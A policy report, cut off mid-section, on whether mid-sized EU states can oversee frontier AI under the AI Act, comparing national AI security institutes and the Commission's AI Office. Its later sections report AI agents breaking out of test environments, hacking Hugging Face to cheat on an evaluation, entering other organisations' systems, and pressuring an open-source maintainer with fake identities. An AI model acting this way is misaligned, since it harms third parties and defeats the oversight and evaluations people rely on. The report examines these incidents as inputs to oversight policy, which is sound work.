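# Whether mid-sized European states can build meaningful oversight of frontier AI

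## Frontier AI, oversight and who does what under the AI Act

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes enormous compute (the processing power needed to train, run or test AI models), and only a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, can pay for it. Shortly before the EU's rules for such models began to apply, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) listed Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral among the developers affected. Of these five, only Mistral, a French company, is based in the EU.

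Oversight of frontier AI is the work public authorities do to learn what these models can do, check how developers handle the dangers, and make developers act when they handle them badly. The EU's main law for this is the AI Act of 2024, which has taken effect in stages. It gives the European Commission authority over the models themselves, which leaves the governments of smaller member states unsure of their own role. Four answers are common: build a national institute that tests models, leave the job to the Commission, share the work between countries, or watch how hospitals, banks and ministries use AI and let others deal with the developers.

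Frontier models can be used, and can cause harm, in a country that has no frontier developer of its own. The European Commission counts a model as being on the EU market once people in the Union can get it as a download, through a cloud service, inside an app, or through an API, a connection that lets other software send queries to the model. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI among the large-scale harms at issue. None of these depends on where the developer is based. If an attacker uses a Californian model to break into a hospital network in Brno, the Czech authorities have to deal with the damage, whether or not they had any say in the model's release.

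"Mid-sized" here means an EU member with roughly 5 to 20 million people. Ireland is near the bottom of that range and the Netherlands near the top, with Hungary, Sweden and Czechia in between. The range is a convention, but it covers countries that have capable civil services and universities but smaller budgets than the largest members. This report compares them with Germany, France and Spain inside the EU, and with the United Kingdom outside it. The AI Act does not bind the British government, which runs its own AI security institute to test advanced models and advise the state.

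### Four tasks of oversight

Oversight of frontier AI can involve four tasks: reading what developers disclose, testing models, checking developers' claims from inside the company, and compelling developers to change a product or withdraw it from the market. Each task is meaningful if its result can change what a developer does, or at least what the state does to protect itself.

Having government staff read developers' technical documentation, safety reports and incident reports is the form of oversight that takes the fewest resources. To learn more than developers choose to disclose, those staff need enough expertise to see when a reported test does not support the conclusion drawn from it. They also need a right to ask for missing information, backed by penalties for false answers.

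Testing means running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The test conditions matter as much as the questions. A tester who can only use the public product may see a refusal where the underlying model would have given a working answer, so a serious test of dangerous capabilities usually needs a version with the safeguards off. It also needs time and hardware, and should preferably take place before release. If a weak test finds no problems, that is poor evidence that the model has none.

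Outsiders cannot confirm some of a developer's claims by querying its model, such as that it ran its safety tests on the final version, that thieves could not copy the model's parameters, or that its monitoring catches misuse. To check these claims, inspectors need access to logs, internal tools and training records, and they need to talk to staff. They must also be able to choose what they examine and report what they find without the developer's approval.

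Compelling changes means ordering a developer to fix, delay or withdraw a model. The order needs a legal basis that applies to a company on another continent and a penalty larger than the profit from ignoring it. It must also come quickly, because developers replace their models within months. One body does not have to do all four things. An institute that only tests models can still matter a great deal if an enforcer acts on its findings, and much of the disagreement about small states is about whether an enforcer would do so.

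### How the AI Act divides the work

The Act divides responsibilities by distinguishing AI models from AI systems. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products (reprinted beside *Article 51* by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on AI risk). An AI system is the finished product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and thousands of systems may be built on the same model.

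Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the rules for general-purpose AI models, and requires it to entrust this work to its AI Office, the department it set up for this purpose. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act's rules for most AI systems in their own countries. They may ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when their own work requires it, but they cannot use those powers themselves. The official reason for this arrangement, given in Recital 162, is to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies at Union level".

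*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, describes the result as a hybrid of centralised and decentralised enforcement. It also reports researchers' view that the decentralised part still dominates the Act as a whole, which risks uneven enforcement. Early signs support this view. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points covered only eight of the 27.

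The AI Board is one of two further bodies that link the national and EU levels. It has one representative from each member state, and the AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, attend as observers. According to Marcelin, the Board advises and coordinates, so a seat gives a government a voice but no direct power over a developer.

The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts, chosen by the Commission, who advise the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview of enforcement, if at least a simple majority of the panel backs a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model, the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to use its powers.

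### The systemic-risk category

The Act places extra duties on developers of a subset of general-purpose models, those with systemic risk. The main test is how much computation went into training. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations on numbers. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach that threshold in about twelve days. The European Commission uses 10^23 operations, a hundredth as much, as its rough marker for a general-purpose model of any kind.

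The threshold creates a presumption that developers can contest. A developer whose model meets the threshold, or will meet it, must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the same notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

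Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. These duties also apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The Act exempts developers of open-weight models from some of its ordinary paperwork if the licence is free enough, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

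A fixed compute threshold soon becomes outdated in this field. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. "Model with systemic risk" therefore now covers many more models than "frontier model", and the AI Office has to decide which of them deserve its attention. A more worrying possibility is that a dangerous model could stay below the threshold as developers get more capability out of each unit of compute. The designation power would then help only if somebody had tested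 the model and noticed the danger.

### The Commission's powers over developers

Developers of new general-purpose models have had to follow the rules since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The law firm WSGR points out that models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Commission may demand the documentation that developers have to keep, plus any further information it needs to judge whether they comply. It may also do so at the reasoned request of the Scientific Panel. A national authority that needs a model's documentation for its own supervisory work can ask the AI Office to request it.

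*Article 92* of the AI Act allows the AI Office, after consulting the AI Board, to evaluate a model if the documents were not enough to settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk at Union level. The Office can bring in independent experts and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means", including source code.

In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified how deep that access goes, which had been left open. The European Commission may ask for the model's weights (its learned parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, which matters because a developer that sees the questions can prepare for them. On paper, this is far better access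 than a paying customer gets. When the Commission picks outside experts, it must consider any contract they had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months.

Articles 91 to 93 do not give the Commission the power to enter a developer's offices or question its staff, so its powers fall short of a full inspection. The Commission can examine the model very closely, but it depends on written answers for much of what happens around the model, such as who signed off on a release and what they knew.

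*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so its power to compel a safer model depends on its ability to test models. If a developer offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

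In emergencies, the July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, based on a prima facie finding of infringement. These measures can include barring a developer from putting a model on the market. This is the only listed power fast enough to use during a model launch. Developers may also contest it first, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures and the Commission introduced them in a regulation about procedure.

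Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. The same ceiling applies whether the developer broke the substantive rules, withheld or falsified information, ignored a requested measure or refused access for an evaluation. The Commission has to show intent or negligence, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, cut or raise the fine. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and notes that the ceilings are higher under EU data protection law (4%) and the EU's law on online platforms (6%).

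It is unclear how often the Commission will use its formal powers. In its guidance, it describes "technical compliance dialogues", its ongoing conversations with developers, as its first choice, and reserves the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

### What the Digital Omnibus moved and postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July. It left the rules on models largely unchanged but changed how responsibility for AI systems is divided between Brussels and the national authorities. The adopted text, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two kinds of system. One is a system built on a general-purpose model by the company that made the model, or by another company in the same corporate group. The other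 is a system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the EU's platform law.

Recital 31 of the regulation (official text on EUR-Lex) presents the change as refining a competence that the AI Office already had where one provider makes both the model and the system. The extension to corporate groups and the big platforms goes beyond that. In practice, the AI Office supervises ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own model, while the Swedish authority supervises a Swedish firm that builds a recruitment tool on the same model.

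National authorities also keep supervising AI systems in several areas even where one company makes both the model and the system. These include AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. Deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, stay under national supervision unless they belong to the provider's group. If a national authority suspects an infringement in a system that the AI Office now supervises, it can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it will not.

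The AI Office has inspection powers over these systems that it lacks over models. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records and ask staff for explanations, and it can impose daily penalties on a company that obstructs them. However, they may enter only premises in the Union, and most frontier developers do their research elsewhere.

The Omnibus also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include systems used in hiring, education and border control, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Recital 40 cites late technical standards and the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities", so the official explanation includes the member states' own slowness. The dates for the bans on certain practices and most of the transparency duties did not change,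 and national authorities already share enforcement of these with the AI Office. Supervising high-risk systems, the heaviest part of their job, does not begin until December 2027.

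## The case for a national institute, and how far countries have got

The AI Act does not stop member states from studying frontier models themselves. Any government can hire experts, buy computing time and test any models it can access. An AI security institute does this work and tells ministers what it finds. The UK founded the first one in 2023. Germany opened its own in August 2026, and the Dutch prime minister has publicly supported creating one.

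### Why a government would want its own experts

In spring 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of a new model, Claude Mythos, after warning that it could find security holes in operating systems. Outside the United States, only the UK's AI Security Institute got access to assess the model's dangers, Marta Granados Hernández wrote for CEPA, a Washington think tank. Within a week the institute publicly warned that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Germans were publicly debating whether attackers could use the model against their financial system, Wählisch recalls in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026). Their government at first had no access to it, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

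A government in that position has to decide quickly whether to tell banks to take systems offline while they patch them, and whether the developer is exaggerating. The developer is an unreliable source on the second question because it gains from looking both powerful and responsible. The American government also classifies some of its own assessments. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, calls the country unprepared, partly because the federal government doesn't know in enough detail what frontier models can do.

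A German institute could have read the British evaluation critically, worked out which German systems resembled the ones in the tests, and told the chancellor how worried to be. It might still not have got access to Mythos, because Anthropic chose whom to let in, and it chose a body with more than two years of published work.

The EU cannot do all of this on a member state's behalf, because its treaties leave national security to national governments. Fox and Leicht (2025), arguing for a German institute in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, written for the think tank Kira, pointed out that the AI Office has no mandate in that field. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, add that the AI Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union market and by harm that can spread at scale along the value chain, without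 reference to how exposed any one country is. If a model made it easy to attack the software behind a single country's water supply, that country would face an emergency, but lawyers could still argue about whether the risk was "systemic".

Because states are responsible for their own security, each government needs some security-cleared staff who understand test results and can combine them with what the intelligence services know about likely attackers. Neither a developer nor the AI Office would normally have that intelligence. But national responsibility for security does not by itself justify a laboratory in each of the 27 member states, since whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent does not depend on which country runs the test.

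Some tests will be done locally or not at all. A developer's safety team can check whether a model writes working attack code in general, but it has no copy of the control software in a Portuguese dam, and the dam's operator would be unwise to send it one. Safeguards trained and tested mostly in English may also work less well in Hungarian or Finnish, and a country of ten million people is a small market, which gives developers little reason to check carefully. Testing this takes native speakers and an ordinary paid account, because the aim is to see how the public product behaves with its safeguards on. Local testing may be the best argument for a national institute in a mid-sized state, because the work is affordable and nobody else has much reason to do it. However, it covers only a small part of what people fear from frontier models.

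Fox and Leicht also argue that a country without experts cannot rely on its allies. Allies may share their findings late or withhold them, especially if the findings affect their own interests. They also need to know that someone in the receiving country can assess the findings and act on them. Even a state that never runs its own tests therefore needs experts. If the British government told the Dutch government in confidence that a new model could break into systems by combining several minor software flaws, someone in the Dutch government would have to know which Dutch networks had those flaws and whom to call.

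These arguments support institutions of different sizes. A small group can read other people's evaluations, receive confidential warnings and check safeguards in the national language. Independent testing of unreleased models, which the British institute is best known for, is a much larger undertaking.

### The British model

The British institute came out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and according to Bitkom it employs more than 250 people on a budget of about €76 million a year. It tests frontier models, researches ways to make them safer, and advises the government. Its work covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risk of losing control of an AI system.

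The institute gives ministers an assessment of a model from someone other than the company selling it, in some cases before release. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to let it evaluate models before they deploy them, CEPA reports, and it has now evaluated more than 30 models. Other departments regularly ask the institute for advice and support, according to Bitkom, so it also provides technical staff to help ministries that could not recruit such people themselves.

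Developers have sometimes changed their products in response. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons. According to CEPA's article, all of them were fixed before the release. But the institute has no power to make a company strengthen its safeguards, delay a launch or submit a model for retesting. Wählisch observes that it needs the companies' cooperation and might lose it by criticising them too harshly. A company can also report that the government tested its model, without revealing what the testers found or whether they thought the fixes were good enough.

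Fox and Leicht give the institute part of the credit for making Britain the third most important force in AI politics, after the United States and China. But the institute's success could itself be partly due to advantages Britain already had. Google DeepMind was based in London, and the institute hired from it. Britain also belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the institute's close partnership with Washington builds on that membership. Sweden or Czechia can copy the institute's mandate but not these advantages.

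Running an institute also carries risks. In July 2026, while the British institute was evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, several of them took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the worst case, Wählisch writes, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute's staff noticed and disclosed the incident, and admitted that they had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. If this can happen at an institute with 250 employees, one with 15 should be selective about which tests it runs.

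### Germany: a quick start and an unsettled future

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Germany joined nine other countries and the EU in a statement supporting the creation of such institutes. Almost a year later, Germany had not acted on it. Fox and Leicht complained in March 2025 that Germany and Italy were the only signatories outside the international network of institutes. German officials had at most an indirect link to the network through the EU's AI Office, which fits in awkwardly because it is a regulator.

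On 8 June 2026, after the Mythos affair, Germany's National Security Council, a committee of ministers under the chancellor, decided to set up a German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). Pralle and colleagues read the decision as mainly about what advanced models mean for German cybersecurity. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the institute is also to review legislation for crises, a task that has had less attention.

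The government began with a "virtual" institute, using staff and skills from two existing agencies, so that it wouldn't have to wait for a new organisation. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, which here means cyberattacks. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) covers safety more broadly, including the danger that people lose control of a powerful system. The digital ministry and the interior ministry share responsibility. The virtual institute was at work by early August, according to a ministry spokesperson whom Pralle and colleagues cite. It officially launched in Berlin on 31 August with little ceremony, as dpa-AFX reported in *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

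Germany took more than two years to decide, then got something running in about two months. The short setup time is encouraging for smaller countries, because most EU governments have a cybersecurity agency and a telecoms or market regulator, and could put a few people from each into a joint team without passing a law.

This shortcut might make developers hesitate to share information with the institute. The government says that the institute is not a regulator, and Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) repeats the official description of it as a "think and do tank". But half of its nucleus sits in an agency that enforces the AI Act. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced in July that it was taking on a key role in implementing the Act, and the BSI has enforcement powers in information security. Pralle and colleagues point out that if a developer showed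 the institute an unreleased model in confidence, the Bundesnetzagentur could use what it learned to ask the Commission to investigate. They suggest that the institute should pass only general findings to the two agencies and withhold confidential information about particular developers.

Proposals also differ on what the institute should study. Bitkom wants it to stick to four dangers of frontier models: offensive cyber capabilities, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. It would leave employment, consumer protection, privacy and AI ethics to the authorities that already deal with them. Wählisch reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want the institute to cover several of those subjects, along with the use of AI in healthcare and policing. Kevin Baum of the research centre CERTAIN warns, in its *Does Germany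 need its own AI Safety Institute?*, against simply building one more centre. He asks for a "roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, developers, industry and the existing agencies.

The government has since widened the institute's remit. The institute is to assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as its risks, and to pass security findings to businesses and civil society. Pralle and colleagues would extend the remit beyond general-purpose models to specialised ones that could do comparable harm, such as models trained on genomes that might help someone design a pathogen. However, they warn that uncertainty about the remit causes problems, because developers want to know whether they are dealing with a scientific partner or a future regulator. The case for a narrow remit is even stronger in a smaller country, because an institute with a handful of specialists would probably do none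 of its work well if it took on bioweapons, hospital software and hiring tools at once.

The German government also hasn't settled the institute's legal form. The leading proposal is a company owned by the federal government, which could pay more than the civil service does. As of 27 October 2026, the government had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). It intends to expand the institute step by step. Germany therefore has an officially named working group with a serious purpose, but it is too early to call it a counterpart to the British institute.

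### The Netherlands: support from the top and no budget

In December 2024 the two Dutch intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator published a joint analysis of AI threats. They concluded that AI acting on its own and gaining control over people was no threat to national security "for the time being" and was very unlikely to become one. They expected the danger to come mainly from people who misuse AI on purpose.

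Events since then have cast doubt on that judgement. During 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their limits in internal cybersecurity tests and compromised other companies' systems. In September, Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked the government whether it had revised the assessment (*Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*, 2026). He also asked which Dutch and European bodies had the authority to detect such a threat, investigate it and, if necessary, stop it at once. Whatever the answer, the exchange is a good argument for permanent expertise, because a 2024 assessment of frontier AI is of little use in 2026 unless somebody has the job of updating it.

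Two members of the lower house had already raised the problem in September 2025. Their motion, *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra* (2025), said that the government had a "blind spot" for AI and called for a council of independent experts to give unsolicited advice. Such a council would be much cheaper than an institute and could warn ministers about trends, but it would have no laboratory and would depend on what developers and foreign institutes chose to publish.

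American export policy then spurred the debate. In June 2026 Laurens Dassen, the leader of the Volt party, questioned the Dutch government about the export ban on Anthropic. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI*, Aerdts (2026), the state secretary for the digital economy and sovereignty, replied that the government had received no advance notice of the American decision. The government agreed that the Netherlands depends on American providers for the most advanced AI. A national institute would not reduce that dependence, but it could tell ministers what the country would lose if access ended and how close the best open-weight alternative comes to the American models.

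On 17 September Prime Minister Rob Jetten responded positively to a proposal from Dassen for a Dutch AI safety institute. According to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026), Jetten would prefer to set it up with countries that already have one, such as France, the UK and Germany. This could mean either a Dutch body with foreign partners or a share in a joint one, and the two would differ greatly in cost and independence.

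Seven weeks later, on 6 November, the Dutch cabinet presented its national strategy, *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It opens with the argument that today's choices will decide how much influence the Netherlands keeps over the development and use of AI. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes a 28-page letter about using AI well, controlling reliance on foreign powers and strengthening national security. The cabinet promises only to look into whether to establish an institute, as IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) reports. The risks it mentions for such a body are cyberattacks and disinformation.

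The Dutch government has set aside the €120 million in the headline, from 2027, to take part in a European AI project that is meant to develop new technology and infrastructure and to strengthen Dutch and European industry. None of it is earmarked for oversight. Bitkom asks for €100 million for the first two years of a German institute on the British scale. The Dutch government could evidently find about that much for AI, but so far it has chosen to put the money into technology and industry.

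The strategy is weaker than what Jetten said in September, though a cabinet may reasonably want a study before it commits money. The slow pace is a bigger concern. In July, Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026) signed the government's international AI strategy, which carried out a motion from May 2024. The MP Chris Stoffer submitted questions about the safety risks of advanced AI on 10 September, and Aerdts (2026) replied on 26 October in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s*. Parliaments often wait that long for answers, but the British institute published its evaluation of Mythos within a week.

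### The other mid-sized states

No mid-sized EU country appears on any of the three lists of AI safety and security institutes that Bitkom, CEPA and Wählisch published in 2026. Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Austria, Belgium, Czechia and Portugal are all missing. The lists are incomplete (Bitkom's leaves out India and Kenya) and would not show a few specialists working inside a cybersecurity agency, so they are good evidence only that none of the eight has a body that outside observers recognise as an institute. The eight are represented in the international network through the EU's membership, as Germany was before 2026.

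Their size cannot be the whole explanation. Singapore is on all three lists and helped to found the network, and its population of about six million is close to that of Denmark or Finland. It is hardly a typical case, though, because it is a rich city-state whose government has invested in technology for decades.

France and Spain show two other ways to organise the work. France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, in February 2025. It brings together four existing organisations with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation, without being a separate legal entity. A smaller country could copy this more easily than the British institute, provided it has four such organisations with staff available. Spain created a supervisory agency, AESIA, which mainly supervises AI systems under the AI Act. AESIA belongs with the market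 surveillance authorities, and Spain is not on any of the three lists either.

| Country | Body | Task | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models, does safety research, advises government | Over 250 | About €76 million |
| Germany | DE-AISI, inside two existing agencies | Assesses advanced models, advises government | Unknown; no long-term plan | Unknown; no long-term plan |
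| France | INESIA, a joint structure of four organisations | Evaluation and security of AI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Spain | AESIA | Supervises AI systems | Unknown | Unknown |
| Netherlands | No institute; government is examining one | Possibly cyberattacks, disinformation and other new risks | None | None earmarked |
| Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Portugal | No institute on the three lists | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

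### Whether findings lead to action

Wählisch raises the most serious objection to all of these plans, which is that exposing a risk does not remove it. An institute may produce impressive research while ministers, regulators and companies go on as before. He wants Germany to decide in advance which authority can demand a correction, when the institute must involve the BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur or the AI Office, and when it should inform the public. Nicolaï has asked the Dutch government much the same question, and a country should be able to answer it before hiring anybody.

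A government can do roughly three things with a bad test result. The first is to tell the developer and hope it fixes the problem, which worked with GPT-5. But the company decides what to fix, and a small country has less to offer in return than Britain does.

A state can also protect itself without a developer's permission. If its experts find that a new model is good at breaking into a certain kind of industrial controller, the government can warn the operators, pay for repairs or disconnect the equipment. The objection is much weaker against an institute in direct contact with the national cybersecurity agency and the ministries that run hospitals and power grids. Local knowledge also matters most when an institute's findings are used this way.

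Finally, the government can pass the finding to the Commission, which has the legal power to act. An institute could supply the technical evidence for a national authority's request, or alert the AI Office to a dangerous model below the compute threshold. But this raises Pralle and colleagues' concern about confidentiality, because a developer that expects an institute's findings to end up in an enforcement case will show the institute less. Britain, which has no AI Act to enforce, has avoided the problem by keeping its institute away from regulation, but an EU member state does not have that option.

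An institute could get around this by starting with models that are already on the market. It doesn't need special access to test a public product or an open-weight model, so it has made the developer no promise of secrecy in return and can send the results straight to Brussels. It will learn about dangers later than the British do, after people have begun to use the model, but a mid-sized state without an early-access agreement would be in that position anyway.

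An institute also needs some protection from its own government. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gave more weight in its mission to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. Wählisch recommends stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. He would judge the German institute by whether its evaluations led a company to alter a model, helped an authority prevent an incident or improved the defences of critical infrastructure. A small institute could report on these points every year, and a parliament could use those reports to decide whether to keep funding it.

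## The case for leaving frontier models to Brussels

Only the European Commission can order a developer to act on what a national institute discovers about a frontier model. Supporters of central oversight conclude that the experts and the money should be in Brussels too. On this view, a mid-sized state does more good by strengthening the AI Office than by building a small version of it at home.

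### One market and one set of tests

A frontier developer would lose little by leaving Czechia, with its 11 million people, but much more by leaving the EU, with its 450 million. Staying in California would not exempt it from the AI Act, because Article 2, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers outside the EU if the output of their AI systems is used in the Union. A Czech minister who wants a safer model can therefore only ask for one, while the Commission can threaten the developer with the loss of a major market.

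The Mythos affair gives this argument some support. Germany at first had no access to the model, whereas Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But an offer is not a completed evaluation, and the British institute assessed the model even though Britain's market is about a seventh the size of the EU's. Developers evidently also care whether a tester is competent and whether they trust it.

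Cost is the other half of the case, since most tests of dangerous capabilities do not need to be repeated in each country. If all 27 member states copied the British institute, they would spend about €2 billion a year and need more than 6,700 people. Nobody proposes that, but even 27 teams of ten would repeat much of the same work in less depth, and would bid against each other and the AI Office for the same few specialists. Some repetition is useful because a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes, but two or three laboratories would be enough.

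A developer also has a good reason not to give all 27 EU member states access to an unreleased model, since each extra tester adds another place where the model or test results could leak. If governments published competing evaluations, the developer could quote the most flattering one. A single supervisor with good access avoids both problems if it has enough staff to use that access.

### Forty people for the most advanced models

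Before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave these figures to the Polish MEP Piotr Müller, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen also said that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a similar count of 36 people in the unit in late July.

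The AI Office's safety unit has to read developers' documents, prepare evaluations and supply the technical side of any case against a company with hundreds of lawyers. The British institute is about six times as large and has no law to enforce. If thirty models were above the Act's compute threshold, the unit's forty people would come to little more than one per model. The Digital Omnibus has expanded the Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so other parts of the Office will also need good people.

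The Office recruited in the summer of 2026. The trade news site Forkast lists technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals among the new roles, and puts the total at about 165 staff. That increase of nearly a fifth should help the Office open and run cases, but only the technology specialists add much to its ability to test a model. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

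The Office can do more than its own staff could alone, because it can draw on outside experts and the Scientific Panel, and ENISA helps with cybersecurity. But its staff still have to choose the tests, supervise the contractors and judge whether a developer's explanation makes sense. With about 40 people, the Office could probably examine a few models closely, but it couldn't do that for every important release.

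### What the Office has done since August

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information about their compliance, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before these requests as very cooperative.

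Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked AI developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how they protect the buildings and machines that hold it. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

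Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions. Some developers of advanced models received none because the Commission had been in close talks with them for months. This may be a sensible use of a small staff, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer received no formal questions because it cooperates well or because it is good at dialogue.

A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. The whistleblower channel may be the most valuable of these, because the Commission's powers over models don't allow it to question a developer's staff, but employees who are worried about a release can now report their concerns.

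The requests that drew the most attention concern safety incidents. On 9 October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. A model from Anthropic had entered the systems of three other organisations without permission.

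The Scientific Panel contributed its own questions. The companies had to report every time a model breached containment, whether the breach affected the EU, and how they had since changed their risk assessment and security practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

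These are good questions, and an authority in The Hague or Prague could not have compelled answers to them. But the enforcement steps that the Commission had made public by late November were only requests for information, and outsiders cannot yet judge whether the Office would notice a misleading answer.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the testing exemption

In July, two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face's production systems. Stan writes that they did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking, and that it was the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems.

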